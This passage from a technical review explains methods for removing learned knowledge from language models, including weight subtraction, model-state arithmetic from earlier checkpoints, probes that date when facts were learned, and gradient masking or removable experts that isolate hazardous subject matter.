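where α sets how much of the change to remove. If the stage came last, θ equals θ₁, so subtracting the whole change (α = 1) simply restores the model from before the stage. If other stages followed, the result depends on how they used the weights that this stage had changed.

In this example, a model has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. Stage A trains u to be 1, changing the weights by (1, 0). Stage B then trains the model by gradient descent until its squared error is zero. The table compares the final weights, minus A's change, with those of a model trained on B alone.

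| What stage B requires | After A and B | After subtracting A | Trained on B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| u + v = 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| u = 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| u = 1 and v = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Subtracting A's update is exact if B uses only v. If B requires the weights to add up to 2, training B adds only the amount still missing after A, so subtracting A's update also breaks B. If B requires u to be 0, training B has already undone A's change to u, and subtracting that change again pushes u past 0 in the opposite direction.

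The saved weights are the same whether B needs both weights to be 1 or needs only v. Subtraction gives the right answer in only one of these cases, so we can't tell from the saved weights alone whether a subtraction is correct. The two stages' changes are also perpendicular in both cases, because A moved only u and B moved only v.

Perpendicular weight changes are weak evidence that stages are separable. *ACLArena* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another. The weight changes from any two stages had a cosine similarity of at most 0.004 in absolute value. But very long random vectors are nearly perpendicular too, and a later stage may rely on weights it did not change.

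If each stage is one small gradient step, the error in the subtraction is η²H_B g_A, where η is the learning rate, H_B the curvature of the loss on B, and g_A the gradient of the loss on A. This is one of the two terms in the Lie bracket that Kwapong used to predict forgetting. It is zero if the loss on B doesn't curve in the direction that A moved the weights.

Weight subtraction comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). In their removal experiments, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the unwanted behaviour, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original pretrained model. This did not undo a past stage of training. When they did this to GPT-2 Large with toxic comments, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

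They also used subtraction to remove eight image-recognition skills, one at a time, from a version of the image model CLIP. Average accuracy on the targeted skill fell from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, while accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Gradient ascent removed more of the targeted skills but cut accuracy on the general test to 16.3 per cent.

### Model-state arithmetic

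Task arithmetic needs no training records, but it measures the change in a model that may already know the unwanted material. Rezaei and colleagues instead measure it in an older checkpoint, a method they call model-state arithmetic:

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the model first saw the forget set.
2. Fine-tune this checkpoint on the forget set. The change in its weights is the forget vector, θ_f.
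3. If retain examples are available, fine-tune the same checkpoint on a similar number of them to get a retain vector, θ_r.
4. Calculate θ_new = θ − αθ_f + βθ_r, and choose the α and β that work best on a small validation set.

The forget vector isolates the forget set from everything else the model learned in the same stage. The method also needs only one old checkpoint, while an earlier method, amnesiac unlearning, stores the weight update from every training step that someone might later want to undo. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per step.

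In the main test, OLMo-2-7B was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, learned facts about 200 invented authors, and then had to forget 20 of those authors. Another language model judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, to a false one, or to the answer of a model retrained without those 20 authors.

| Method | True answer forgotten | Matches retrained model | Other authors retained |
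|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Model-state arithmetic, checkpoint just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Model-state arithmetic, checkpoint at 3.7 trillion tokens | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| Model-state arithmetic, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Task vector from the final model | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
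| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU scored highest on both forgetting and retention, but the model it produced often refused to answer, so it rarely matched the retrained model. Model-state arithmetic came closest, although more than half of its answers still differed from the retrained model's. The researchers tuned every method with a score that used the retrained model's answers, which a developer would not have in practice.

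Model-state arithmetic worked best on misinformation. Training on false documents about well-known people and things cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.8 to 44.3 per cent. Model-state arithmetic restored it to 64.0 per cent, while the best of the other methods reached 49.2 per cent and a task vector from the final model reached 44.5 per cent. For OLMo, the method recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy even with a checkpoint from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that training on false documents changes the weights in an unusually distinctive way.

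### Why the checkpoint should come before exposure

To test removing material that a model learned well before the end of training, Rezaei and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 1B about the invented authors and then trained it on about 20 million tokens of web text. They compared three checkpoints for building the forget vector.

| Checkpoint | True answer forgotten | Matches retrained model | Other authors retained |
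|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 24% | 66% |
| Pretrained base model | 79% | 39% | 68% |
| Instruction-tuned model, just before the authors | 83% | 45% | 70% |
| After the authors, before the web text | 73% | 37% | 70% |

The web text alone had already caused much of the forgetting. Without it, the same model had forgotten only 5 per cent of the true answers and retained 98 per cent of its knowledge of the other authors. The test shows that the subtraction still works after some later training, but there was less left to remove.

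The checkpoint that had already seen the authors gave the worst result. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that when a model already knows the forget set, further training on it gives a noisy estimate of its influence. A result in *Model Merging* (2026) helps explain this. After one epoch of gradient descent, the change in the weights is exactly the negative gradient multiplied by a constant, and this remains approximately true after several epochs. Subtracting the change is therefore much like taking a gradient ascent step with a gradient from earlier in training.

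At a checkpoint that has not been trained on facts about the authors, this gradient is large and points towards what the model has to learn. Once the model has fitted those facts, the gradient is small and mostly reflects the details it still gets wrong.

Another experiment fits this explanation. The model learned about the authors, trained on web text, then learned about the authors again. With checkpoints from before the first exposure, 37 or 38 per cent of answers matched the retrained model. The figure was 31 per cent with the checkpoint after the first round, 35 per cent with the checkpoint after the web text, when the model had partly forgotten the authors, and 30 per cent with the final model. These differences are small, but they suggest that developers should record when a model first sees material as well as when it last does.

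Using an old checkpoint doesn't improve every method. When Rezaei and colleagues calculated NPO's update on the pretrained base model and applied it to the final one, retention of the other authors fell from 92 to 53 per cent. They also didn't retrain their unlearned models on related facts, so we don't know whether removal by model-state arithmetic lasts.

### A trace of training order inside the model

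Someone who downloads a model may have no training records. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in Memory*, 2025) found that the model's internal activity can still show roughly when it learned something. They gave 16,000 famous people made-up names, split them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about one group after another. Then they asked the model about each name, using a form of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, and averaged its internal activity for each group. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

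They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's activity, to tell two stages apart. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On names they had not seen, the probes were 91 per cent accurate for the first stage against the last, but only 52 per cent for the first against the second and 62 per cent for the fifth against the sixth.

The trace mostly follows the latest exposure. Retraining the model on an early group moved that group to the "recent" end of the line. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also made it look more recent. But after 30 further epochs on all six groups mixed together, probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy. Differences in activation size or model confidence did not fully explain the effect.

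Without training records, a probe could help someone guess which facts a model learned late. To train it, they would need facts of known age, which they might get by fine-tuning a copy of the model on new facts in a known order. Even a probe with 90 per cent accuracy would flag mostly older facts if few facts were recent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 facts come from the last stage, and the probe is equally accurate on old and recent facts. It would flag 90 recent facts and 990 older ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged facts would be recent.

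The trace alone would not make subtraction possible, because it doesn't show the earlier weights or the change to them. For models with public checkpoints, such as OLMo, a rough date could help someone choose a checkpoint. But model-state arithmetic needs one from before the first exposure, and the trace would give the wrong date for material that appeared repeatedly in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the trace could date knowledge from pretraining.

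### Building the separation in

Developers can also decide during training where a model stores certain knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology.

Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the model had to learn to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

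They then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on a mixture of biology and other articles. After the reserved weights were removed, the model needed 350 steps to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 325 steps, and one that had also not trained on medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 350. By this measure, removing the reserved weights was about as durable as leaving the biology out of training.

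The labels don't have to be complete. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. The changes from training on the unlabelled Spanish text were mostly in the reserved weights, apparently because the labelled text had already made them the best place to store Spanish.

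The separation made training less efficient. The finished Wikipedia model was about as good on general subjects as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less compute. Before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with about 15 per cent of the compute. Looser masking raised this to about 70 per cent but made the removal less complete. Both models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured loss on text instead of testing for dangerous abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the idea by adding a small module for each labelled dataset, and developers can switch each module on or off.

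Developers can also add this kind of separation after pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight new experts to each layer of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They trained only the new experts and the router on text about hazardous subjects, and trained the original experts on general text without using the new ones. They then deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

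In Qwen3.5, this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, where guessing scores 25. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8 per cent, while a model unlearned with RMU alone went from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. The comparison favours the new method because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb relevant updates. The result therefore applies to further training by the developer and doesn't show how easily an outsider could restore the knowledge in the released model.

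The RMU step also caused much of the drop in accuracy. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6 per cent. But deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left accuracy at about 79 per cent, so the new experts did hold some of the hazardous knowledge.

Changing how a model is fine-tuned can also make weight subtraction more precise. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the weight changes for different tasks closer to perpendicular. In one test with an image model, subtraction then lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 10 more percentage points.

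### Does separability come from order or from design?

Knowledge can be made separable by design, even if it wasn't learned in its own training stage. Shilov and colleagues trained on biology and the other subjects in a single run, but they could remove biology because they controlled which weights the biology data changed. Jin and colleagues partly separated knowledge that their models had acquired in pretraining, without needing to know when.

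Order alone guarantees a clean removal only if the stage was the last one and the developer kept the checkpoint from before it. Restoring that checkpoint removes everything the stage taught, including anything worth keeping. If another stage followed, a clean removal depends on whether the later training built on the earlier change, as the two-weight example shows. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by masking gradients for the same material in an early, a middle and a late stage and comparing how long the model takes to relearn it in each case.

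Training records can also make the last stage the easiest to remove. Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent was usually slowest on the stage learned last, but a developer can undo that stage exactly by restoring the checkpoint from just before it, which takes almost no computation. If developers expect to have to remove some material, it therefore makes sense to teach it last, in its own stage, and to keep that checkpoint.
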